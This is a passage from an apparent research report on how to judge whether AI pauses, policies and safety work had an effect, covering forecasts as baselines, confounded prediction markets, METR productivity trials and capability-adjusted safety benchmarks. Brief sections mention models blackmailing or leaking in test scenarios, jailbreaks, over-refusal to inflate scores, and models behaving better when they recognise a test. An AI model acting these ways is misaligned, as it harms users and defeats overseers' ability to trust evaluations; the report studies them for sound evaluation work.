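Limits on automated research are harder to model, because people disagree about how fast American AI would improve without them. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose moving resources away from dangerous research only once it crosses a set threshold, and note that AI under such a policy might still improve much faster than it does now. If it did, the American pace would be above "unchanged" in the table, and China would fall further behind even under a policy described as a slowdown.

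#### Does cutting off distillation make slowing down safer?

If American developers ended drafting completely, their lead in the model would double to 13 months. But China's progress would then no longer depend on theirs, so each month of progress they gave up by slowing down would reduce the lead by a full month instead of half a month. After a year at half pace the lead would be seven months, twice the 3.5 months with drafting. On these assumptions, the US keeps a larger lead if it cuts off distillation before slowing down.

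That result depends on Chinese developers continuing as before after the loss. If they do more original research instead, they will progress faster on their own, and the extra lead will shrink over time. We can't tell from the record since 2023 how strong that response would be, because American developers have never slowed down for long enough to test this, and Chinese developers have never had to manage without them.

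## Asking forecasters and participants what would have happened

When trends, comparison groups and models of the inputs all leave the baseline in doubt, evaluators can ask forecasters beforehand what they expect to happen without the intervention, and ask participants afterwards what they would have done without it. Evaluators can easily collect these answers, but checking whether they are right is hard.

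### Forecasts as baselines

A forecast published before an intervention can serve as its baseline, and nobody can adjust it later to suit the result. But forecasters often don't make clear whether their forecast assumes no intervention. If they have allowed for the chance that governments will slow AI down, the forecast already includes part of the slowdown, and an evaluator who uses it as the baseline will underestimate the intervention's effect.

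The AI Futures Project, a group that regularly forecasts AI progress, found this ambiguity in its own work. Its documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some of its forecasters had assumed that they did not. In August 2026 it announced that its forecasts would now describe what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which gives evaluators an explicit path without such slowdowns.

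But it is a more extreme baseline than "no pause". If OpenAI had not paused in August, it would still have spent time on ordinary safety tests, and Chinese developers would still have been short of chips. The gap between the forecast path and what happens is therefore the combined effect of everything that holds AI back, plus any error in the forecast.

That error could be large. The group's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A simple version of the forecast extrapolates *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. It assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals:

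months until the milestone = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts today's uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed at 20. On these figures, uplift reaches the needed level in 21 months, in spring 2028. He treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for today's uplift, and starting from there would take 44 months, until spring 2030. Uncertainty about this one input therefore shifts the date by up to 23 months, which is enough to hide the effect of a year-long pause.

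The forecasts also change quickly. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A policy's apparent effect could therefore shift by more than a year depending on which forecast an evaluator uses. The obvious choice is the last forecast published before the policy.

Even a missed date may be weak evidence of a slowdown. Another of the group's forecasters, Brendan Halstead, gives a 60% chance that the Automated Coder arrives by January 2030 at full speed, which leaves a 40% chance that it arrives later without any slowdown. If a treaty that worked would raise the chance of a late arrival to 80%, a late arrival would be only twice as likely if the treaty worked as if it did nothing. Someone who began with even odds would then end up about two-thirds confident that it worked after seeing a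 late arrival.

### Grading AI 2027

The group's best-known forecast is AI 2027, a detailed scenario it published in April 2025. Because the scenario includes many numbers, the group could later compare actual progress with the pace it had predicted. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August 2026 the group put it at 70–90%, and used 75% as a single figure.

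Someone could read the first grade as a slowdown of a third. But no law or pause in 2025 plausibly slowed AI by anything like that much, so most of the shortfall must come from the forecast. The individual measures support this reading:

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
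| A company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Revenue was ahead of the scenario, while the coding score was far behind it. Separate forecasting errors would explain that combination more easily than a general slowdown would.

Some of the shortfall came from errors in the scenario rather than from events in 2025. Its estimate of uplift at the start of 2025 was too high, which made progress from the true starting point look slow. According to the scenario team's later reply to a reader, this was partly because METR had not yet published the trial described below. Progress on time horizons was at 66% of the pace shown in the scenario's accompanying graph, but the graph contained an error, and progress was at 104% of the corrected pace.

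The grade also depends on how the authors averaged the predictions. Because seven of the 15 were about compute, they averaged within categories such as compute and revenue before combining them. Taking the median of all the predictions would have given 84% instead of about 65%. By August, when the grade rose to 75%, the authors had dropped some old predictions and changed how they graded uplift, so the rise doesn't measure acceleration.

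Anyone using a scenario as a baseline can treat 2025 as a placebo test. If this group's forecast was off by a third in a year without a major slowdown, a similar miss in a year with one should not be taken as evidence of the slowdown's effect. Respondents to a separate survey on AI in 2025 made different errors. They predicted that the top score on the same coding benchmark would reach 88% by December, but it reached 81%, and they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make more aggressive benchmark forecasts, so the baseline depends on who answers.

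An evaluator can try to correct for such optimism by asking for two forecasts, one with the policy and one without, but the estimated effect will still rest on the forecasters' opinion of the policy. Suppose they predict a top ECI score of 181 with a new law and 185 without it. The law passes and the score turns out to be 178, three points below their forecast. If the evaluator assumes the other forecast was also three points too high, the baseline becomes 182 and the estimated effect is −4. That is the difference between the two original forecasts, and the calculation would give the same result whatever the observed score. The observed score shows how optimistic the forecasters were about AI in general, but it can't test their opinion of the law.

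### Kennedy's warning

Arms control has an example of the same problem. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that, unless efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded, the number of nuclear powers might rise from four to ten by 1970 and to 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 China and India had tested nuclear devices and Israel was widely believed to have weapons, bringing the total to seven.

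Supporters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, can say that it prevented eight to 13 countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. But Kennedy may also have overestimated how many countries wanted them. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and had reason to stress the danger. Many countries with the industry to build nuclear weapons had their own reasons not to, including the cost and the protection of a nuclear-armed ally.

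The treaty entered into force only in March 1970, so it can't explain much of why the world had about six nuclear powers by then instead of the ten Kennedy feared. American pressure and security guarantees might explain it, but Kennedy would have counted those as success too, so we still can't tell from the numbers how far his forecast was wrong.

Kennedy's forecast was conditional on the efforts failing, and they did not wholly fail, so strictly it was never tested. A forecast of AI progress at full speed has the same weakness, because once someone slows AI down, nobody can find out whether the forecast was accurate.

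### Why a conditional forecast is not an estimate of an effect

A *conditional forecast* is a forecast of an outcome, assuming that a stated event does or does not happen. In a conditional prediction market, people bet on the outcome and get their money back if the condition isn't met. If one market is on harm from AI with a pause and another is on harm without one, the difference between their forecasts isn't necessarily the effect of pausing.

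*Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) explains why such a market doesn't measure the effect of a pause on harm. The market estimates how likely forecasters would think harm was if they learned that a pause had happened, and learning this would also give them evidence about why it happened.

Imagine 10,000 possible futures. In 2,000 of them AI is already dangerous, and in the other 8,000 it is mild. Governments can partly tell the difference, so they pause in 60% of the dangerous futures and 10% of the mild ones. A pause always halves the risk of serious harm, from 20% to 10% if AI is dangerous and from 2% to 1% if it is mild.

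| | Futures | Futures with harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI, pause | 1,200 | 120 | 10% |
| Dangerous AI, no pause | 800 | 160 | 20% |
| Mild AI, pause | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| Mild AI, no pause | 7,200 | 144 | 2% |
| All futures with a pause | 2,000 | 128 | 6.4% |
| All futures without a pause | 8,000 | 304 | 3.8% |

Pausing in all 10,000 futures would give a 2.8% risk of harm, and never pausing would give 5.6%. But perfectly accurate forecasters would report P(harm | pause) = 6.4% and P(harm | no pause) = 3.8%, because most pauses happen in the dangerous futures. This is an example of *confounding*, in which something else, here the danger, affects both the decision and the outcome. A politician who read the forecasts as effects would wrongly conclude that pausing makes harm more likely.

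The bias can also make a pause look more effective than it is because, as with voluntary pledges, the companies that pause may be the ones that would have caused less harm anyway. An evaluator therefore can't correct the numbers without knowing why companies pause.

A real market shows how hard these prices are to interpret. In 2022 forecasters put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. Dynomight combined this with the 5% chance of a declaration and the 6% overall chance of nuclear use to work out the other branch:

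(0.06 − 0.05 × 0.18) ÷ 0.95 = 5.4%

Forecasters put the risk more than three times as high with a no-fly zone. They may have thought that air clashes would escalate. They may also have thought that declaring the zone would show NATO's leaders to be unusually aggressive, and so more likely to take other risks. Dynomight thinks the first explanation is probably right, but the prices fit both.

Anders_H had already made this point in 2015, in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, as an objection to *futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that governments use conditional markets to choose policies. Dynomight's later *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* compares the problem to the evidence on vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels have lower death rates, but they are also thinner and richer, and randomised trials find at most a small benefit.

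### Getting causal answers from forecasters

#### Making some decisions at random

If a coin flip decides whether there is a pause, the pause no longer gives information about the danger. In the example above, forecasters would report 2.8% and 5.6%, the true risks with and without a pause. But a government consults forecasters to help it choose well, and here it would have to ignore them.

Dynomight suggests randomising the decision only occasionally. The decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision-maker does as they like, including following the market. On 20, a coin flip settles the decision and the bets stand. Forecasters have a reason to estimate the effect of the decision, because their bets pay out only when the decision was random. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a more general rule, under which the best option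 can be very likely to be chosen as long as every option has some chance. The payouts must grow as that chance shrinks. For example, if an option has a one-in-ten chance of being chosen, the organisers multiply the stakes on it by ten.

No government will accept a one-in-40 chance of having to halt AI development at random, and forecasters wouldn't believe a government that promised to accept it. The method suits smaller and more frequent decisions, such as which research grants to fund. Dynomight proposes collecting bets on the results of 100 possible trials, running five chosen at random to settle those bets, and using the forecasts to pick which of the other 95 to fund.

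#### Giving forecasters the decision-maker's information

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that the bias exists but thinks organisers can avoid it. In his account, it arises when the decision-maker acts on information that arrived after forecasters set the price.

An experiment he discusses illustrates the sequence. Coin A comes up heads 60% of the time. Coin B has either two heads or two tails, with a 59% chance of two heads. People bet on both coins and learn which kind coin B is before betting closes. The organiser then flips whichever coin has the higher price. Coin A is the better choice at the start, but traders bid far more for coin B. This was sensible, because if coin B turned out to be all tails, the organiser would flip coin A and refund the bets on B, so a bet on B would usually count only if B was certain to land heads.

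Hanson's remedies are to let people who know what the decision-maker knows trade in the market, and to announce the timing just before the decision, so that no new information arrives between the final prices and the decision. If the date is uncertain, organisers can hold a market before each possible decision and include "wait" as an option. In the pause example, forecasters who knew that AI was dangerous would put the risk at 10% with a pause and 20% without one, while those who knew the danger was mild would put it at 1% and 2%. Both groups would correctly conclude that a pause halves the risk.

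This could work for a vote in a legislature on a fixed date, if members get no secret briefings. It would work much less well for an emergency pause. OpenAI paused after discovering what its own agents had done, so only insiders had the decisive information, and they got it shortly before the decision. Letting those insiders bet would also give them a financial interest in the outcome.

Dynomight discusses two partial fixes. The first is to ask about outcomes well after the decision, which rules out the outcome causing the decision but not a third factor causing both. The second, which Dynomight attributes to Hanson, is a market that counts only if a vote is nearly tied, on the assumption that the result is then almost random. But narrow votes are rare, and a law that barely passes may face more resistance than one with broad support.

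#### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has instead used conditional forecasts to find out what evidence would change people's minds about AI risk. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three highly skilled generalist forecasters. Each estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that they thought were at least 10% likely and would substantially change their estimate. The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions and asked eight skilled forecasters how likely each event was and how their extinction estimate would change if it did or didn't happen.

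The researchers ranked questions by *value of information*, which depends on how much an event would change someone's opinion and how likely the event is. A question about an event that will almost certainly never happen has little value, even if the event would transform that person's opinion. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

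Such a tree can help an evaluator in 2030 by recording in advance which events informed people regarded as signs of a safer or more dangerous path, but it does not show which policies worked. The forecasters rated a website question about restrictions on compute at 0.13% of the maximum possible value, against 6.34% for a question about AI causing large-scale deaths with an ineffectual response. They may have thought restrictions unlikely or useless. But they could also have thought that restrictions would reduce the risk and also be a sign that the risk was high. These two effects on their forecasts would partly cancel out, making an effective policy look uninformative.

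The ranking of individual questions is tentative because there were only eight forecasters. The experts were also unusually worried about AI and the generalists unusually sceptical, so differences between the two groups may not come from their training.

### When people estimate their own counterfactual

Participants, like forecasters, have seen only one of the two outcomes, though they seem better placed to judge the other because they know their own plans and have experienced the intervention. A trial of AI coding tools made it possible to check what people say about the outcome they didn't experience.

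In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers for METR who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks from their own project and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. The programmers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, while recording their screens.

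The estimated effect is the average time with AI divided by the average time without it, minus one. The figures below are for a task that takes an hour without AI.

| | Change in time | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' prediction beforehand | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

The developers' opinion hardly changed after months of first-hand experience, and they got the direction of the effect wrong. Outside experts did no better. Economists predicted a reduction of 39%, and machine learning specialists predicted 38%.

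The slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025) considers the obvious objections. Any extra effort developers made on tasks without AI, in order to beat the machine, showed no sign of fading over time. Developers left only 13 tasks unfinished, split about evenly between the two conditions, so they don't seem to have abandoned tedious tasks when they couldn't use AI. They also defined the tasks before the coin flip, so they could hardly have tailored them to the tools.

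METR (2025) described "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" as a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers". A developer never does the same task both with and without AI, so nothing in ordinary work corrects a wrong guess about how long it would have taken the other way.

#### When nobody wants to be in the control group

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, using newer tools and recruiting ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced completion time by 18% for the returning developers (95% interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers even the central estimates unreliable.

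Developers had become reluctant to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. The people and tasks that benefited most from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing from the study, so the true time saving is probably larger than the estimates.

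Evaluators of other popular interventions could face the same difficulty. Once people depend on something, those who agree to go without it are no longer typical, so even a randomised comparison loses its value. The best time to run a trial is before the intervention becomes normal. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments and higher pay, which might persuade more people to comply.

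#### A survey of what AI adds

In early 2026 METR also surveyed 349 technical workers about what they gained from AI. METR asked about the value of their work as well as its speed, because people tend to do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may not matter much to the project. The median answer was that AI made people three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording.

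The respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025. Developers in METR's first trial had a similar belief about their speed. They thought AI had cut their time by 20%, which would make them 1.25 times as fast, but the measured times showed that AI had slowed them down. The two groups did different work, so the survey answer may still be right, but its agreement with the developers' earlier belief is not evidence for it.

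METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. They may have learned from the first trial to discount their impressions, or they may have overcorrected. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. It looked closely at the seven people who gave answers of ten or more on at least two measures of value. It could see the finished work of two of them and is confident that both exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may over-represent people with strong opinions about AI.

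Such self-reports feed into the forecasts discussed earlier. Surveys of Anthropic's staff put coding uplift at 1.25 in autumn 2025 and 4 in spring 2026, and the AI Futures Project uses that growth as evidence for how fast uplift is doubling. It argues that exaggeration matters little unless it has increased over time, but constant exaggeration also matters when uplift starts close to one. If staff always overstate uplift by a fifth, the true values are 1.04 and 3.3. Uplift minus one then grew 56-fold instead of 12-fold, and the doubling time is little more than one month instead of about two. The two surveys also differ in method, since the first figure is a median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Kokotajlo's estimate of a five-month doubling time is more cautious than either calculation, partly because he defers to colleagues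 who think uplift is growing more slowly.

### What participants in training programmes say

Field-building programmes recruit and train people to work on AI safety. To judge their effect, organisers often ask former participants what they would have done without the programme. METR's developers got the same kind of question wrong, and programme participants face additional difficulties. A career happens once, so they can't learn from repeated attempts. Gratitude to the programme, or a wish for it to keep its funding, may bias their answers. They may also underestimate how persistent they would have been after a rejection.

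METR's trial shows that sincere, experienced people can all err in the same direction, in which case surveying more of them would not help. But the size of the error in the trial can't be used to correct people's judgments about their careers. Judging a career is very different from judging the time saved on a two-hour task, and some people know that they had another offer in AI safety or were about to start a job in banking.

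Researchers can check participants' answers against the careers of narrowly rejected applicants. If a programme ranks its applicants, those just below the cut-off are similar to those just above it. Suppose 40% of the last people admitted work in AI safety two years later, and three-quarters of that 40% say they would not be doing so without the programme. Their answers imply that the programme raised the share working in AI safety by 30 percentage points. If 25% of those just below the cut-off also work in AI safety, the comparison implies an increase of only 15 points.

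That comparison has problems of its own:

- Rejection may discourage people who would have carried on if the programme had never existed, which makes the programme look more effective.
- Rejected applicants may join a similar programme instead. The comparison then shows what this programme adds to the alternatives, which is useful to its funder but says little about training in general.
- If the field has a fixed number of jobs, graduates may simply take the ones that rejected applicants would have got. The gap between the groups could be large even though the field has not grown at all.
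- The result applies to borderline applicants. The strongest ones may have needed the programme less.

Sample size is also a problem. Detecting a difference between 25% and 40% takes about 156 people in each group, by the formula given earlier for comparing two percentages. A programme with 20 close cases on each side of the line each year would need eight years to reach that number. Several programmes could pool their data, or each could hold a lottery among applicants it considers equally good.

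Rejected applicants can also show how accurate self-reports are. After making its decisions but before announcing them, a programme could ask every applicant what they will do if rejected, then later compare the rejected applicants' predictions with what they did. If half of those who expected to leave the field stay in it, that is a reason to be sceptical of similar claims by participants. The organisers should make clear that the answers can't affect selection, because applicants might otherwise exaggerate how much they need the place.

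### How accurate are counterfactual judgements?

Forecasters usually learn how accurate they are by comparing their forecasts with what happens, but they can't do this for counterfactuals, which never happen. IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, tried to work around this problem with a programme called FOCUS. Analysts who review an intelligence failure often conclude that a different method would have prevented it. Such claims are rarely tested, but IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* points out that they are very often the basis for lessons learned.

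IARPA's *Intelligence Value* explains that because nobody can rerun history, the programme had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. In a simulation, researchers can change a past decision and run events forward again from that point. In Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, the psychologist Barbara Mellers, who worked on one of the competing teams, described the task as making counterfactual forecasts by intuition and checking them against simulated games.

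*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) applies the idea to AI forecasters using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. Forecasters receive a report on the state of a game and answer questions about its future. For causal questions, the researchers create paired worlds, with and without an intervention, so they can score forecasts of the difference.

Someone could test a pause in the same way if they built a convincing simulation of the AI industry. But the result would depend on the rules they chose for how companies and governments respond, which is what people disagree about. People might also do well at Freeciv because they know the game, not because they are good at judging counterfactuals in general. A good score would be better than no track record, particularly if the same people did well in several very different simulations, but it could not show that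 they would judge a real treaty correctly.

Researchers have also tested language models on real policies whose effects are already known. In May 2026, *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 cases from economics and social science. Each model answered every case ten times with each of five prompt styles, and 79.6% of the 8,000 answers were correct.

That figure overstates the models' ability. On 14 of the cases they only had to answer yes or no, and they got 98.7% right. But the correct answer was "no" in at least 13 of the 14, so always answering "no" would have scored at least 93%. On the other 26 cases the models had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, and they scored 69.3%, compared with 33% for guessing. The models also varied widely, from 94.3% for GPT-5.2 to 51.7% for the older GPT-4.1, and newer ones may do better still.

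Some of the errors were consistent. When some day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. The models got this case right only 39% of the time, although it is one of the best-known results in behavioural economics. He argues that intuition misleads the models when the true result is surprising. The evidence for this is mixed, since on the three-way questions the models did about equally well on surprising cases (69%) and obvious ones (68.2%).

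The models' sensitivity to the prompt is more worrying for policy work. In He's tests, accuracy on the three-way questions rose from 72% to 93.1% when the models were asked to reason step by step. It fell to 34.2%, about the level of guessing, when they were instead told that analysts agreed the policy had no effect. If someone asks a model to judge a training pause and includes a few confident articles on why pausing is futile, the model could repeat the articles' conclusion in what looks like an independent opinion.

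He also chose cases prominent enough that they probably appeared in the models' training data, whereas no study has yet established the effect of a pause in AI training. And his questions cover only the direction of an effect, with the options "increase", "decrease" and "no significant change". Few people doubt that halting a training run delays that run, but people disagree about how much it delays AI as a whole, and these options can't settle that.

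## Separating the effect of safety work from general progress

To judge safety research, evaluators need a baseline for how safe AI would have become without it, which depends partly on general progress. A more capable model misunderstands fewer instructions, makes fewer factual mistakes and is better at noticing when a request is harmful. If a company's last model scored 65% on a safety test and its new one scores 77%, its safety team may have contributed a lot to the improvement or nothing. Evaluators should compare the 77% with a baseline, which is the score they would expect from the new model's capability alone.

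### How "Safetywashing" measured the overlap

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how closely popular safety benchmarks follow capability. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the benchmarks on the same scale.
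2. Find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that best captures how the models differ (their first principal component). This sum is each model's capability score. It accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models.
3. Rank the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. At 100% the more capable model is always the safer one, at zero the rankings are unrelated, and at −100% they are reversed.

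The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly therefore measures little that a capability test would not. Ren and colleagues call any correlation under 40% low.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
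| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat refusals | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the safety benchmarks examined in one study tracked capability closely, so a developer can raise its scores on them simply by training a larger model.

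The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of topic. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Imagine two perfectly calibrated models, one that is always 90% sure and one that is always 60% sure. Both have a calibration error of zero. The Brier score, another common measure, also penalises uncertainty, so in its simplest form the two models score 0.09 and 0.24 (lower is better). Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation with accuracy of 95.5% for the Brier score but only 20.1% for calibration error. If a company presented an improved Brier score as better calibration, the improvement could simply reflect a model that gets more answers right.

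To estimate what a particular piece of safety work added, an evaluator has to compare a model's benchmark score with the score its capability predicts. The correlation between scores and capability isn't enough, because it can be high even if the safety work succeeded and low even if the benchmark is poor.

### A worked example

The scores below are invented. Models A to D received ordinary safety training, and the developer of E also used a new safety method. A straight line fitted to A to D gives:

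predicted safety = 31 + 0.5 × capability

The *residual* is the actual safety score minus the predicted one.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Gain over previous model | Predicted safety | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | | 51 | −1 |
| B | 50 | 57 | +7 | 56 | +1 |
| C | 60 | 62 | +5 | 61 | +1 |
| D | 70 | 65 | +3 | 66 | −1 |
| E | 80 | 77 | +12 | 71 | +6 |

E scored 12 points higher than D. Five of those points come from E's greater capability, and one comes from D scoring a point below what its capability predicts. The remaining six are the estimated effect of the new method. D's developer could advertise a three-point improvement over C, even though D is slightly less safe than predicted.

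The evaluator should leave E out when fitting the line. Including E makes the line steeper and shrinks E's residual from 6 to 2.4, because the new method then raises the baseline used to judge it.

Even the 6-point residual is weak evidence. A straight-line fit to four earlier models with this much scatter gives a 95% prediction interval of about ±9.6 points for E. With 30 earlier models, equally spread and equally scattered, the interval would be about ±3.2 points, and a residual of 6 would fall outside it.

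On tests such as those for sycophancy, safety scores fall as capability rises. If each extra point of capability lowers the safety score by half a point, a model with ten more points of capability should score five points lower on safety. A developer that kept the safety score steady would have done something useful, even though its chart showed no progress.

### What newer models show

The models in Ren and colleagues' study are now old. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, made a similar adjustment for up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, using rankings instead of raw scores. They measured capability with two knowledge tests. More capable models were better at completing ordinary retail tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers expanded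 the comparison to 40 models. Resistance to jailbreaks was almost unrelated to capability at first (0.08) and weakly related in the larger group (0.34). Sampling error could explain both changes.

Wang and colleagues also found large differences between developers whose models were similarly capable. After they adjusted for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in rankings on blackmail and leaks, and for more than half on jailbreaks. The study can't confirm the obvious explanation, that some companies train their models more carefully, because each company contributed only a few models and tests of knowledge may miss the skills that matter when a model acts as an agent.

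Their early results show how easily a small sample can mislead. With seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising harmless behaviour by agents and refusing harmful tasks, which looked like a strong trade-off. The correlation was 0.02 with 18 models. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

Comparing models from the same company helps separate the effect of safety work from general progress because those models probably receive similar safety training. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which concerns human rights in everyday situations, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 higher on avoiding harm. If each company's models did receive similar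 safety training, greater capability alone adds almost nothing to the score for avoiding harm on this test.

Two other studies also find weak relationships with general capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between capability and a model's tendency to act safely. It measures capability by LMArena, a public vote on which chatbot gives better answers. Ren and colleagues had counted the same vote, under its earlier name, as an alignment benchmark, so researchers disagree about whether it measures capability or alignment. *AgentPerturb* (2026) measured how much agents' performance falls under controlled disruptions. Among ten recent models, the more capable ones tended to lose slightly less performance, but the relationship wasn't statistically significant. DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash differ by one point on a capability index, yet on one benchmark, one model's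 performance fell more than ten times as much as the other's.

The best evidence that safety work has had an effect beyond general progress concerns misuse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of malicious request. Capability probably can't explain a gap that large. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on jailbreaking, compares models' scores on a science test with their resistance in a public hacking competition, and finds only modest gains in resistance as capability rises. It attributes the 40-fold difference to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers that watch for harmful conversations. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, similarly concludes that safety training reduced vulnerability much more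 than greater capability would predict.

But the 40-fold figure compares only two models and does not describe the industry as a whole. The UK AI Security Institute found that safeguards vary greatly depending on the developer, the type of request and whether anyone can download the model. It also broke the safeguards of every system it tested.

### How the adjustment can go wrong

#### Safety methods that raise capability

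Suppose the new method in the worked example also raised E's capability score from 70 to 80. Without the method, E would have scored about 66 on safety, so the method's full effect is 11 points. The residual is only six points, because the adjustment removes the part of the benefit that came through capability.

The right figure depends on what the method is being compared with. For a developer deciding whether to use the method on a given model, the relevant figure is the full 11 points. A funder may instead want to know how much more the method improves safety than an equal gain in capability from any other source would, and that figure is six points. The funder may also see the ten points of extra capability as a drawback.

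The simplest way to measure a method's effects on safety and capability is to train the same model with and without it, then test both versions. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular, since anyone can get a better score by using a more capable model. That is a good reason to distrust leaderboards, but an evaluator can still run the comparison.

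#### Models that already had safety training

The line fitted to models A to D predicts the score of a model with ordinary safety training from its capability. A residual can therefore show whether a developer did better than its peers, but not whether a technique they all adopted worked. If all five developers had adopted a method that raised every score by six points, the line would have risen by six points too, and the residuals would be the same as if the method did not exist.

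The slope may also include the effect of safety work. Companies that can afford the most capable models can also afford the largest safety teams, so fitting a line to their results attributes the effects of both to capability.

Ren and colleagues partly checked this by repeating their analysis on 27 base models, which have not yet been trained as chat assistants. TruthfulQA scores still had a 70% correlation with capability, compared with 81% for chat models, and the correlation for sycophancy was nearly unchanged. So training as an assistant did not create these relationships, although it made TruthfulQA scores rise more steeply with capability.

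Release date causes a similar problem. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 among 12 capability benchmarks, but the scores also rise with release date. Several separate abilities that improved over the same years would explain this pattern as well as one underlying ability would. If safety training also improved over those years, its effects will look like a product of capability. Comparing models released at about the same time would help, but few developers release a frontier model in any given month.

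#### Safety is not one thing

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of up to 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. A single "safety" factor explained only 47% of the differences between models. Three factors explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests whose harm depends on context. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness.

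Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A developer could therefore get a large positive residual on the refusal tests by making its model refuse more of everything. An evaluator should calculate residuals for both kinds of test, so that the extra refusals appear as a trade-off instead of an improvement.

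#### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when someone is testing it may behave better than in ordinary use, and more capable models are probably better at spotting tests. If so, part of the upward slope reflects behaviour that lasts only as long as the test, and a developer whose models are unusually good at spotting tests could get a large residual without doing any safety work.

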